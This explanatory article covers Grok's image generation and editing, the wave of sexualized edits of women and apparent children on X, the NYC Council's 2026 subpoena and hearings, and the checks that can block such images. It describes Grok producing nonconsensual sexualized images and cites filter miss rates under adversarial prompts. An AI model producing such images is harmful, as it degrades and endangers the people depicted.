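# Grok's image generation and editing and the New York City Council's 2026 inquiry

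## Grok, the company that makes it, and who governs in New York

Grok is an artificial intelligence chatbot built into the social network X. From late December 2025, people used its image tools to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized pictures. Researchers estimated the rate at several thousand an hour in early January, and regulators in Europe, Asia and North America opened inquiries. On 28 September 2026 the New York City Council, the city's legislature, sent Elon Musk and the company behind Grok a subpoena, a legal order to testify that a court can enforce. The company sent nobody to the hearing on 5 October, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google took part. It agreed to testify only after the Council said it would go to a judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC.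 A company manager testified on 16 October, and Council Speaker Julie Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable," quoted in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

The Council's inquiry covered more than images. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, from the civic technology group BetaNYC, lists the 5 October session as "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence"; it ran for ten hours and had 106 speakers. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, linked the hearing to a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems, some of them belonging to federal agencies. By 16 October the subject had narrowed to SpaceX and Grok. In a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, published in ABC Color as *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026), Menin rejects the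 company's answers on Grok's safety. "Safety" here can mean the filters that stop a sexual picture or the number of staff who work on the risks of AI in general, and witnesses at the hearing spoke about both.

### The chatbot and the network

Musk founded the company as xAI in March 2023, and it released Grok to paying subscribers of X that November. The name Grok refers to both the chatbot and its underlying family of models, which produce text, images and video. In August 2024 Grok began generating images, and in March 2025 it began editing photographs that users uploaded. Grok Imagine, a tool for images and video, followed in August 2025.

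People can use Grok on X, on its website and in its app. On X, a user can reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and type a request, and Grok posts its answer in the same public thread. When the request was "put her in a bikini," the woman and anyone else reading the thread could see the altered picture. On the website and in the app, the result goes to the person who asked, and outsiders rarely learn of it unless that person shares it. Researchers could therefore collect pictures from X far more easily than from the app, which affects any estimate of how many were made.

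The tie between chatbot and network also bears on who is responsible. Apps that digitally undress people in photographs existed for years before Grok, but their makers generally did not own the social networks where the images circulated. With Grok, one group of companies generated the images, published them and set the rules for removing them.

### The company's names and owners

That arrangement dates from 28 March 2025, when xAI bought X Corp., the company that runs X, in an exchange of shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt, and put both under a new parent, X.AI Holdings. This structure was in place when the sexualized images began to spread in December.

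SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, while the first investigations were under way. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) described a merger of two privately held firms ahead of a planned stock market listing. Musk justified the deal in terms of computing power, particularly data centers in orbit, and the headline *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) comes from his argument.

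The company took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026, when its account on X announced "We are now @SpaceXAI." People often date the name about five months too early, probably because of the February purchase. In May, while the company was still called xAI, Musk said that it would cease to exist as a separate company and that Grok and X would become the AI division of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. Gizmodo welcomed the July announcement with relief and reminded readers that SpaceXAI owns X. Later accounts tend to use the new name for earlier events, such as the lawsuit that the British member of Parliament Jess Asato filed against the company on 3 June, a month before the change. Asato testified to the Council in October about sexual images of her.

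Musk announced the next change on 4 October, the day before the first Council hearing, posting that the unit would become SpaceXSI. The Reuters report in Daily Maverick, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), and Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) both attribute the change to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The company's X account switched to SpaceX Super Intelligence on 10 October, and its website and legal terms carried the new brand by 13 October. The company therefore skipped one hearing as SpaceXAI and attended the next as SpaceXSI. The timing looks odd beside a subpoena, but neither report connects the change with the Council.

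| Date | Event | Company's name at the time | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Sexualized images spread on X | xAI | X.AI Holdings |
| 3 June 2026 | Asato sues | xAI | SpaceX |
| 28 September 2026 | The Council issues its subpoena | SpaceXAI | SpaceX |
| 5 October 2026 | First hearing, which the company misses | SpaceXAI | SpaceX |
| 16 October 2026 | Second hearing, at which the company testifies | SpaceX Super Intelligence | SpaceX |

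The name "SpaceXAI" stayed in use in New York after the last change. Menin's statement of 13 October complained about the absence of "SpaceXAI," and BKReader used the name a week later. Other outlets named the parent company instead, including IBTimes UK in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) and CBS News in *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, but they describe the same witness and hearing. Below, "xAI" refers to the company up to July 2026, "SpaceXAI" refers to the company in its dealings with the Council, including the second hearing, and "SpaceX" refers to the parent alone.

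### Four terms for the images

The names for the pictures are also confusing. Four terms recur in the laws and studies, and their meanings overlap but differ, so a figure for one is of little use in estimating another.

A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexual picture of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. It may come from a camera or an AI model. If a man uploads a colleague's vacation photograph and has a tool remove her clothes, the result qualifies, and so does a real nude photograph that a former partner leaks. The legal wrong lies in the missing consent, so researchers who collect thousands of images from a website can record how much skin is showing but can't tell from the pictures whether the people in them consented.

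For that reason, most counts use the broader category of sexualized images, which can include underwear, swimwear and suggestive poses. Suppose the man asks for a picture of his colleague in a bikini. A researcher would probably count it, and the colleague may feel just as violated, but many laws on intimate images would not cover it. The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish such images, requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct. Canadian legislators debated this boundary in April 2026. They amended a criminal justice bill to cover "nearly nude" pictures, then voted down a proposal to cover pictures of people in transparent bathing suits or covered in blood or bruises. Users had asked Grok for both kinds of picture.

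Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexual images of children, and many laws include images made by AI. One example is a school portrait of a 14-year-old that a classmate has altered into a nude. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it, and merely possessing CSAM is a crime under US federal law. Age is hard to establish when counting these images, so a reviewer can say only that a person appears to be under 18, and studies of Grok's output use similar wording. A picture of the same 14-year-old in a swimsuit would be included in a tally of sexualized images of minors, but a prosecutor would have to consider the pose, the framing and the wording of the statute before calling it CSAM.

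A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, made with AI. It need not be sexual. For example, a video in which a council member announces a resignation that never happened is a deepfake. The former partner's leaked photograph is sexual but isn't a deepfake, because it wasn't made with AI. One bill before the New York City Council, Introduction 504, would prohibit unauthorized AI-generated depictions of elected officials. As BKReader describes it, the bill would apply whether or not the depiction is sexual.

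At the second hearing, Menin demonstrated that Grok would produce a sexualized image of her within seconds. The image was a sexualized deepfake, but it was hardly nonconsensual, since Menin had arranged the demonstration. A tool that receives a photograph or a name with a line of text cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented, because it would receive the same information if a stranger made the request.

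### Who can do what in New York

New York City is part of New York State, and each makes its own laws. The City Council has 51 members, who elect a Speaker to lead them and pass city laws, called local laws, by majority vote. The mayor may sign or veto a bill, and two-thirds of the Council can override a veto. Much of the Council's work happens in committees. The Council settled committee membership and Menin's leadership team on 15 January 2026 (New York City Council, 2026). The full Council met as a single committee on 5 October. The Committee on Technology held the 16 October hearing, and Menin took part.

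New York City has regulated AI before. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, describes Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated hiring tools, as the first law of its kind in the nation. The report also notes that states and cities are working out their own approaches because there is no broad national law. The Council wrote Local Law 144, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an agency under the mayor, enforces it. A city law on AI images would need a similar agency to enforce it, since the Council has no inspectors or prosecutors of its own.

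The Council's other task is oversight, usually of the city government. In October 2024 its technology committee questioned the mayor's technology office about its AI plan. According to a New York City Council notice, an official testified that the office had completed 31 of 37 promised actions, and the office resisted proposed oversight legislation. City officials do not always attend hearings. *NYC council grills absent mayor's office over pied-à-terre tax rollout* (Formoso, Prussin and Soisson, 2026) reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration skipped an August 2026 hearing on a tax on second homes, citing pending litigation. That same month City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) noted that Menin had often spoken of strengthening oversight but had not yet issued a subpoena, a power the Council rarely uses. In September *The City Council has subpoenaed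 Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reported that her first had gone to that company. It was an ambitious first target, because the Council votes on city agencies' budgets and will see their officials again next year, but has no such hold over a company based in Austin, Texas.

Hearings also inform legislation. The Council was introducing AI bills before any of the companies had testified, and Menin told Fortune that it was not trying to "stifle innovation" (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). The Council cannot rule that a company has broken the law, fine it for the images or order it to change Grok, so Menin's "unacceptable" was a political judgment with no legal effect of its own. The Council also has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

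New York State has its own legislature, made up of a Senate and an Assembly. Both must pass a bill before it goes to the governor, and state law prevails where a city law conflicts with it. In September 2024, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez testified at a Council hearing about a bill on government use of AI that had passed both houses that year, according to the transcript published by citymeetings.nyc (2024), but the Council had no vote on that bill.

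The attorney general, Letitia James, who is elected statewide, is largely responsible for enforcement at the state level. She can investigate a company and sue it under state consumer protection law without asking the Council or the mayor. James and Menin sometimes act together, and the New York City Council publicized a joint announcement about the national census on 1 October 2026, four days before the first AI hearing, but neither can direct the other. A New Yorker whose photograph Grok had altered could complain to the attorney general or sue in a state court. The Council could take her testimony and write a law for later cases, but it could not award her damages or have the picture removed.

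## How Grok makes and edits an image from a text prompt

Grok uses two models to make an image. The chatbot reads the request and writes a description, and a separate image model turns that description into an image. xAI changed the image model several times between 2024 and 2026, and it added photo editing some months after image generation.

### The features from 2024 to 2026

Grok first made images in August 2024, with the release of Grok-2. It used Flux.1, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs, and xAI presented the partnership as an experiment, as heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation* reported. Only X Premium and Premium+ subscribers had access, according to TechRadar's *Grok-2 arrives on X with AI image creation*. Fortune (2024) attributed much of Grok's "fun" to a deliberate lack of strong safeguards.

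On 9 December 2024 xAI introduced Aurora, its own image model built from scratch, according to The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official* (2024). Data Phoenix's *Grok just got a new image generator and a free usage tier* noted that Grok gained a free tier at about the same time. Aurora could take a photograph as input, but xAI promised the editing feature for later. The feature arrived in March 2025, when Social Media Today reported that users could describe a change to one element of a picture and Grok would alter only that element.

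By April 2025 people could also edit pictures in other users' posts. They pressed and held an image in X's mobile app to open a menu, which few people noticed, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). Grok Imagine followed in August, with video as well as images and a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Around Christmas, X added an "Edit image" button to its website that appeared whenever a user moved the mouse over a picture. Musk promoted it on 25 December with a video in which someone adds two children to a photograph of a couple, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025).

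By that winter, Grok had been editing uploaded photographs for nine months, but news reports often treat the ability as new. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) calls editing a new feature, and Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* dates the arrival of image generation to the start of 2026, more than a year too late. The button made editing much easier to find, and Roboin predicted on 26 December that more people would use it for that reason. This order of events suggests that convenience mattered more than any new technical ability, although xAI could have changed the model or its filters at the same time.

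New models came out throughout 2026. On 28 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI opened Grok Imagine to outside programmers. Its announcement, *Grok Imagine API* (2026), mainly advertised video. Next came a slower image model with sharper detail. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image Quality* lists the model as supporting edits that use reference images and masks, which mark the part of a picture to change. SpaceXAI, whose website still carried the xAI name, released Image 2.0 on 7 August. According to xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026), the model ranked second on Arena, a public leaderboard, for both making and editing images. Documentation for programmers followed four days later, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). Image 2.0 was therefore the newest image model when the Council held its October hearings, but the counts of sexualized images from the previous winter concern older models.

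### From a sentence to a picture

When a user asks Grok for "a woman in a blue coat at a bus stop," the chatbot first decides whether the request calls for a picture. If it does, it writes its own prompt for the image model and chooses the picture's shape, as xAI's *Image Generation Tool* explains.

The rewritten prompt can be much longer than the user's request. In an example from Apidog's *Image Generations*, a copy of xAI's guide for programmers from April 2025, the user types "A cat in a tree" and the chat model expands it to a gray cat with green eyes on a thick branch, in a suburban backyard by day, with a breeze in its fur. For the bus stop, it might add the woman's age, the cut of the coat and the weather. A filter that checks only the user's words therefore misses the text used to generate the image.

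The image model, Aurora, then generates the image. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora as an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network" trained to predict the next token in a mixture of text and images. A token is a number that stands for a small piece of data, such as part of a word or a patch of a picture. "Autoregressive" means the model produces tokens one after another, each depending on those before it. "Mixture of experts" means the network contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, which saves computing power.

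A model of this kind starts with the tokens of the description. It estimates how probable each possible first image token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next. If c is the description and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the image, the probability of the whole picture is a product of these single predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

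The bar means "given." Once the first tokens have produced a blue left sleeve, a blue right sleeve becomes much more likely than a green one, so the coat comes out in one color. When the sequence is complete, a separate decoder converts the tokens into pixels.

Flux, the model that Grok used first, belongs to the diffusion family, which works on the whole picture at once. During training, engineers take a real picture x₀ and mix it with random noise ε, which looks like the static on an old television. In the version that Flux uses, the mixture is

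xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

where t runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The network learns which way to change a noisy picture to bring it closer to a clean one that fits its caption. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and applies such changes in a series of steps. In the bus stop picture, a bluish blur might appear first, then the outline of a coat, then its buttons. Models like Flux do this on a compressed version of the image to save work, a method called latent diffusion. Robin Rombach, the head of Black Forest Labs, co-wrote the paper that introduced it, according to *Out of the Black Forest*.

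A diffusion model can therefore keep adjusting every part of the picture until the last step, while a standard autoregressive model does not change a token once it has picked it. Users see little of this difference, and it probably doesn't explain the controversy over Grok's images. They were already controversial in August 2024, when Grok still used Flux to make them. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 is also autoregressive, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, so Aurora's design was not unique to xAI.

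xAI has published little else about its image models. It trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet," but the announcement does not give the model's size, name the sources of the pictures or mention whether xAI removed nude images or photographs of children before training. Those omissions matter for the later dispute, because a model that has seen few nude bodies will usually draw them badly. The announcement of Image 2.0 covers features and rankings and leaves out the architecture altogether. ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Imagine* states that Grok Imagine runs on Aurora, but ImagineArt is a reseller, and its page does not cover Image 2.0. The account of tokens above therefore fits Aurora and may not fit the model that Grok uses now.

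### What changes when the user supplies a photograph

Now suppose the user has a photograph of a woman in a blue coat at a bus stop and types "make the coat red." The image model receives both the photograph and the words. xAI's *Image Editing* describes sending a source image and a prompt in a single request, and according to xAI's *Image Overview*, the edit changes the picture "while preserving relevant context." In the formula for an autoregressive model, the photograph and the description both appear to the right of the bar, so every prediction depends on both.

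xAI has not published the internal steps Grok follows to edit an image, but its description of Aurora as a model that takes text and images together implies roughly this sequence. The chatbot recognizes a request to change an existing picture and writes an instruction, perhaps "change the blue wool coat to red and keep everything else the same." The system converts the photograph into a form the image model can process, and the model begins to produce a new picture. Only the coat is meant to change, so the most probable tokens for the woman's face and the bus stop are those that reproduce the photograph. For the coat, the instruction makes red tokens more probable, while the photograph still determines the folds, buttons and lighting. The decoder turns the tokens into pixels, and after a content check the user gets a picture of the same woman in a red coat.

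The model preserves the face by redrawing it closely, which can introduce small errors. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits with OpenAI's models can alter details the user wanted to keep, and it recommends pasting the edited part back into the original when a region must stay identical. Users can also limit changes by wording the prompt carefully. In an example from Runware, which resells access to Grok's model, the prompt asks the model to change a white sneaker's color but keep its shape. Image 2.0 added a "magic wand" that confines the edit to the region the user points at.

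Users can edit a picture repeatedly. After asking for the red coat, a user can type "now make it evening," and Grok edits the picture it has just made. Image 2.0 also accepts up to five pictures in one request, compared with three in xAI's documents from May 2026. A user could therefore combine the woman from one photograph, the coat from a second and the street from a third.

If a user asks Grok to remove a woman's coat in a photograph, the photograph doesn't show what is underneath, so the model has to generate a sweater that plausibly fits her build, the season and the light. When people used Grok to undress someone in a photograph, the body in the result was also made up. Friends and colleagues could still recognize her face, so the picture could humiliate her even though it didn't show her actual body.

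Editing also lets users target private people. From text alone, an image model can draw a recognizable likeness only of someone who appears often in its training pictures, which in practice means celebrities and politicians. xAI advertised this ability with a picture of Musk as a character in the American cartoon *Rick and Morty*. With editing, the user supplies the likeness, and one photograph of a classmate or neighbor is enough.

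### Where people could use the tools

There are five main ways to reach Grok's image tools, and they differ in who learns of the result.

| Where the user asks | Who sees the result | What the pictured person could do at launch | Free at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public reply that tags Grok on X | Anyone who can read the thread | Report the image after Grok had posted it | Yes, with daily limits |
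| The "Edit image" function on X | The user, and X's audience if the edit goes up as a reply | No way to opt out and no notice | Yes, with daily limits |
| The Grok website | The user | Very little, since she would rarely know | Yes, with limits |
| The Grok app | The user | Very little, since she would rarely know | Yes, with limits |
| The developer interface | The programmer and the customers of the programmer's product | Very little, since she might not know that Grok was involved | No |

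On X, Grok's image generation was first released only to subscribers and later opened to free users. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could make and edit images there without paying until 9 January 2026, when xAI began to require a subscription. On that day, the separate Grok app still made images for people without a subscription.

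The most visible way to request an edit was a public reply. Typing "@grok make the coat red" under the woman's post would put the edited picture in the same thread. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes how users flooded Grok's own X account with requests to remove people's clothes. A woman who wanted to prevent this had to make herself less visible on X, and IOL's *How X users can limit Grok's access to their images* (2026) recommends protecting the account, limiting who can reply, not posting identifiable pictures and removing old ones.

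With the "Edit image" function, the user typed the change into a box, without having to write a public request, and Grok returned the picture in seconds. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that edits were posted as replies and that the owner of the original was not notified. A second button turned the photograph into a six-second video with sound. Creative Bloq's *Controversial new AI image editor has artists deserting X again* reported that all images on X had the edit option.

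Artists found few ways to prevent these edits. X's privacy settings only kept their work out of AI training. Glaze and Nightshade, which alter an image so that models trained on it learn badly, had no effect either, because Grok was editing the image, not training on it. Some artists posted their work as GIFs, which did not show the edit button, but anyone could still download a GIF and upload it to Grok. Roboin could only suggest that artists use their profiles to ask others not to edit their work.

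X's terms of service may explain why it saw no need for permission. Users grant the company a license to modify what they post and to let others do the same, which according to Roboin may cover edits with Grok. But the license comes from whoever uploads the photograph, so if a friend posts the picture from the bus stop, the woman in the coat has not agreed to it.

The same gap affects a setting X added in March 2026 that lets people block Grok from editing photos they upload. Gülen (2026), in *You can now stop Grok from editing your photos on X*, found the setting in the iPhone app, where X had introduced it without an announcement. Engadget pointed out that it stops only edits requested by tagging Grok in a reply. The setting also gives the choice to the person who posts the picture, who may not be the person in it.

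Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* reported that in April X added Grok and a brush for blurring faces to the tool people use to edit their own photos before posting. This is a sixth route, though a less troubling one if the photos show only the person posting them.

If the user uses the Grok website or app instead, the woman in the coat has no post to report unless the user shares the result. Blocking replies to her posts on X doesn't affect copies that people have saved.

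The developer interface lets programmers send requests to Grok's models from their own software. Programmers had to pay from the start. Cyber Daily's *xAI adds new image generation capabilities in API* (2025) gave the price as $0.07 an image in March 2025, with up to ten images for each prompt. By November 2026, the price had fallen to $0.04 for Image 2.0, according to xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, with an extra charge for the input picture in an edit. A programmer can submit the web address of a public photograph without downloading it first. Other companies resell access, so apps that do not carry the Grok name may use its model to make pictures.

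Programmers who add the image tool to a chatbot through the developer interface can also set its "action" to "generate," which lets Grok make new pictures but not edit existing ones. The default allows both. With the "generate" setting, the user could still get a picture of an invented woman in a red coat, but the chatbot would not alter the photograph from the bus stop. This option bears on the later argument over safeguards.

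## The checks that can stop a harmful image, and which ones Grok had

A company that runs an image tool can stop harmful pictures before training the model, while the tool handles a request, or after a picture is online. Before January 2026, xAI had rules against pornographic pictures of real people and against sexualizing children, and it filtered requests for CSAM. But it also advertised nudity as an attraction and told its chatbot to assume that users meant well, and its model cards reported no tests of how any check performed on pictures. Several state attorneys general argue that this looseness was a business decision, while xAI blames users who broke its rules.

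### From training data to account bans

Any check can err by letting a harmful picture through, a false negative, or by blocking a harmless one, a false positive.

The earliest check is on the training data. Engineers run software over the pictures and captions and remove those that look sexual or illegal. If the filter is too loose, the model learns to draw nude bodies. Image models can combine things they learned separately, so one trained on clothed children and nude adults may be able to produce CSAM even with none in its training data. If the filter is too strict, it also removes paintings, medical drawings and beach photographs, and the model draws people badly. Either mistake is expensive to fix because the company has to retrain the model.

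Once the tool is running, it can screen the request. A classifier, a small model that sorts inputs into categories, scores the user's words for sexual content, and the system refuses if the score is above a threshold the company chose. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as a nurse's request for a diagram of a breast examination. Often the words alone don't show whether a request is abusive. A request to swap a coat for a swimsuit is ordinary if the photograph comes from a clothing catalog but abusive if it shows a classmate.

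That is one reason to screen the uploaded photograph as well. The system can compare the photograph's digital fingerprint with lists of known CSAM. This rarely gives a false match, but it finds only pictures already on a list. A classifier can estimate whether the photograph shows a real person and how old that person looks. It will mistake some 16-year-olds for adults and some adults for children, so a cautious company would refuse sexual edits of anyone who looks younger than about 25.

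The chatbot can also refuse a request. Whether it does depends on training examples of requests to answer or decline, and on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation. Because the chatbot works with the whole conversation, it handles context better than a simple filter, but a user can mislead it about who is in the picture. An overcautious chatbot also refuses legitimate requests, such as an art student's request for a figure study.

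A classifier that inspects the finished image can catch nudity that nobody requested. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025) quotes a reporter for The Verge who got topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift from Grok Imagine in August 2025 without asking for her clothes to come off. A filter on the reporter's prompt would have found little to block. But image classifiers mostly respond to skin and posture, so they can allow a degrading picture of a clothed person and block a Renaissance painting of a nude Venus.

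Limits on publication depend on the account and where the picture will appear. The system can show the result only to the person who requested it, hold it for review or cap the number of pictures an account makes in an hour. The user can still save a private result and post it elsewhere, and these limits also slow down people making harmless pictures, such as birthday cards.

Removal depends on someone reporting the image and a moderator checking it against the rules. Malicious reports can get satire or lawful photographs removed, while a slow or narrow response leaves copies online. Virginia and Oregon, which sued the company in November 2026, cite a study that found almost 30% of the sexualized images of children it identified were still on X a week or more later. Many remained at separate web addresses after X had removed the posts, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok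 chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

Finally, the company can suspend users or report them to the authorities based on their accounts' requests. A suspended user can open a new account, and a mistaken report can bring the police to a parent who edited a bath-time photograph. Reports also have to be usable. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes Oregon's claim that xAI, beginning in 2025, sent more than 135,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects them in the United States. According to the state, fewer than 13,500 initially had enough information for investigators to act on.

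Companies combine these checks because no single check catches everything. If a request filter misses 20% of harmful requests and an image filter misses 20% of the resulting pictures, only 4% get through both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). This calculation holds only if the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. If the company has set both to allow swimwear, the second filter won't stop the swimwear edits that the first one lets through.

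A filter can also block many harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and its filter misses 3% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will stop 9,700 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, and let 300 harmful ones through. Customers whose harmless requests are blocked may complain or leave, while many of the people in the 300 harmful images have never used the service. A company that listens mainly to its customers will therefore be tempted to loosen the filter.

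A ban on all sexual content makes most of this easier. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider for *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* that a company without a "hard line" faces a more complex problem with more gray areas. Once a tool allows adult nudity, its filters have to tell adults from teenagers and real people from invented ones, which is much harder than telling nude from clothed. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated CSAM in their work.

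### Why a photograph doesn't show consent

Age and nudity are at least partly visible in a picture, but consent isn't. If the woman in the blue coat asks to see herself in a swimsuit, her request looks the same as a stranger's.

An image system can recognize a celebrity's face and refuse the request. To do the same for private people, a company would need a face database of the whole public, which would create a serious privacy problem of its own. Even a perfect match would only identify the person. It wouldn't show whether they had agreed to the edit or to letting anyone else see it.

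A company could ask for evidence, such as a live selfie that matches the uploaded photograph. This would let the woman edit her own picture and prevent the stranger from editing it, but the company would have to collect biometric data from every user who wants such an edit, and the check doesn't work well for group photographs. Refusing sexual edits of all photographs of real people is simpler. The system would then refuse the woman's edit of her own picture, a false positive, but it would no longer have to determine whether the person consented. It would still have to distinguish photographs from realistic AI images, and it would need a definition of "sexual" that settles whether a bikini counts.

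### Grok's rules, tests and instructions

xAI's written rules didn't settle that last question. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 2 January 2025, banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualization or exploitation of children. It also banned violations of privacy and attempts to get around safeguards. A nude edit of a colleague broke these rules. A bikini edit of the same colleague might have counted as a violation of privacy, but few people would call it pornographic. The version in force since August 2026, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), names "undressing or nudifying real persons" and covers any alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context.

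X had separate rules for posts. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March against xAI, X and SpaceX, quotes X's promise of "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and cites its ban on intimate pictures made or shared without consent. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that the policy on children could extend to computer-generated images. So a nude edit that Grok posted in a public thread could break both Grok's rules and X's.

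A usage policy sets rules for users but does not itself block images. Model cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's testing and limits, are better evidence of working filters. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions safeguards against requests for CSAM. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes input filters and a fixed system prompt in the developer interface that contains a reminder of the safety policy. The last card before the surge of sexualized images was the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November. It describes a policy of refusing requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" while not refusing too many sensitive or controversial ones. It also lists CSAM among the subjects that a separate filter rejects.

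The card gives error rates for that filter only on biology and chemistry. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when testers added text designed to trick it. For chemistry, it missed 0% and 12%. The model itself answered 5% to 7% of several thousand harmful prompts in six languages, depending on its configuration. xAI didn't report a miss rate for CSAM requests or any false positives, and it didn't test image generation or editing. The biology figures show that the company knew how much worse a filter could perform against determined users, but they don't help much in estimating how often Grok would undress someone in a photograph.

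| Check | What was public about Grok before January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training data | The Grok 4.1 card mentions filtering for "quality and safety" but doesn't discuss the image models |
| The request | A filter for CSAM requests, with no published error rate |
| The uploaded photograph | In August 2025, Grok Imagine did not offer spicy mode for real photographs |
| The model's refusal | Training to refuse requests with clear unlawful intent |
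| The finished image | No test results in the model cards |
| Publication | Grok posted edits straight into public threads when users tagged it |
| Removal | A "Report Issue" button in Grok, and X's own rules |
| Sanctions | Suspension or termination of accounts, and reports of suspected CSAM |

xAI also published the system prompts for its chatbot, and these have become important evidence against it. Virginia's complaint states that they told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. They also placed few restrictions on sexual content, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report.

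The instruction about "teenage" is literally correct, since a 19-year-old is both a teenager and an adult, but it also tells Grok how to resolve a doubtful case. A mistaken refusal only denies an adult user a picture of an imaginary 19-year-old, whereas Grok may produce CSAM if it wrongly complies. The same prompts contained safety rules that Grok was to treat as "the highest priority," above any other instructions, as summarized in Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. Grok therefore had explicit limits, but other instructions made it less likely to recognize when a request had crossed them.

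### Spicy mode and the rules of rival tools

xAI launched Spicy mode with Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025. It was one of four options for turning a generated picture into a video, and an xAI employee wrote on X that it "can do nudity." According to the Consumer Federation of America, the feature was initially for paying users and became free for everyone on 7 August. The federation led a coalition of consumer and children's groups that asked federal and state authorities to investigate.

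The coalition found on 11 August that Grok Imagine did not offer the spicy option for real photographs that users uploaded. But it offered the option for pictures it had generated, including ones that looked like real people, which made the Taylor Swift videos possible. The age check was weak. On phones, the year of birth was already filled in as 2000, and on the web, the button for users over 18 was highlighted. The coalition warned that xAI could lift the restriction on real photographs at any moment and that this would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes."

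Nearly five months later, the harm came instead through the Grok account on X, which was editing real people's photographs in public threads. Many of the edits put women in swimwear, which did not require spicy mode. In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a follow-up letter from the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) contrasts the standalone app, which had made it harder to use real photographs, with the X account, which undressed people on command. Winters attributes the result to "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company.

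The Baltimore complaint quotes promises that spicy mode did not accept photographs of real people and strictly prohibited sexual deepfakes. The complaint attributes these promises to xAI's marketing, but its footnote cites a website outside xAI's domain. The quotes are therefore poor evidence of what xAI told its customers, although the coalition did observe a restriction on uploads in August.

Musk has defended adult content in Grok, writing that it was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans," as in R-rated films, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. On this account, the company permits nudity, but not of real people. The rule is clear, but enforcing it requires distinguishing real people from imaginary ones, which is hard for filters to do.

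Google and OpenAI set stricter limits. Google's rules for its AI tools prohibited pornography and intimate images made without consent, and OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited nonconsensual intimate content. The Verge's reporter contrasted Grok Imagine with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, rival video generators that had safeguards against explicit content and celebrity deepfakes. All three companies banned sexual pictures of real people who hadn't agreed to them. The main difference was that xAI allowed and advertised adult nudity. Having a rule doesn't prove that a filter works, and the attorneys general who later wrote to xAI acknowledged that people can abuse other AI platforms too.

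### The allegation that weak safeguards were deliberate

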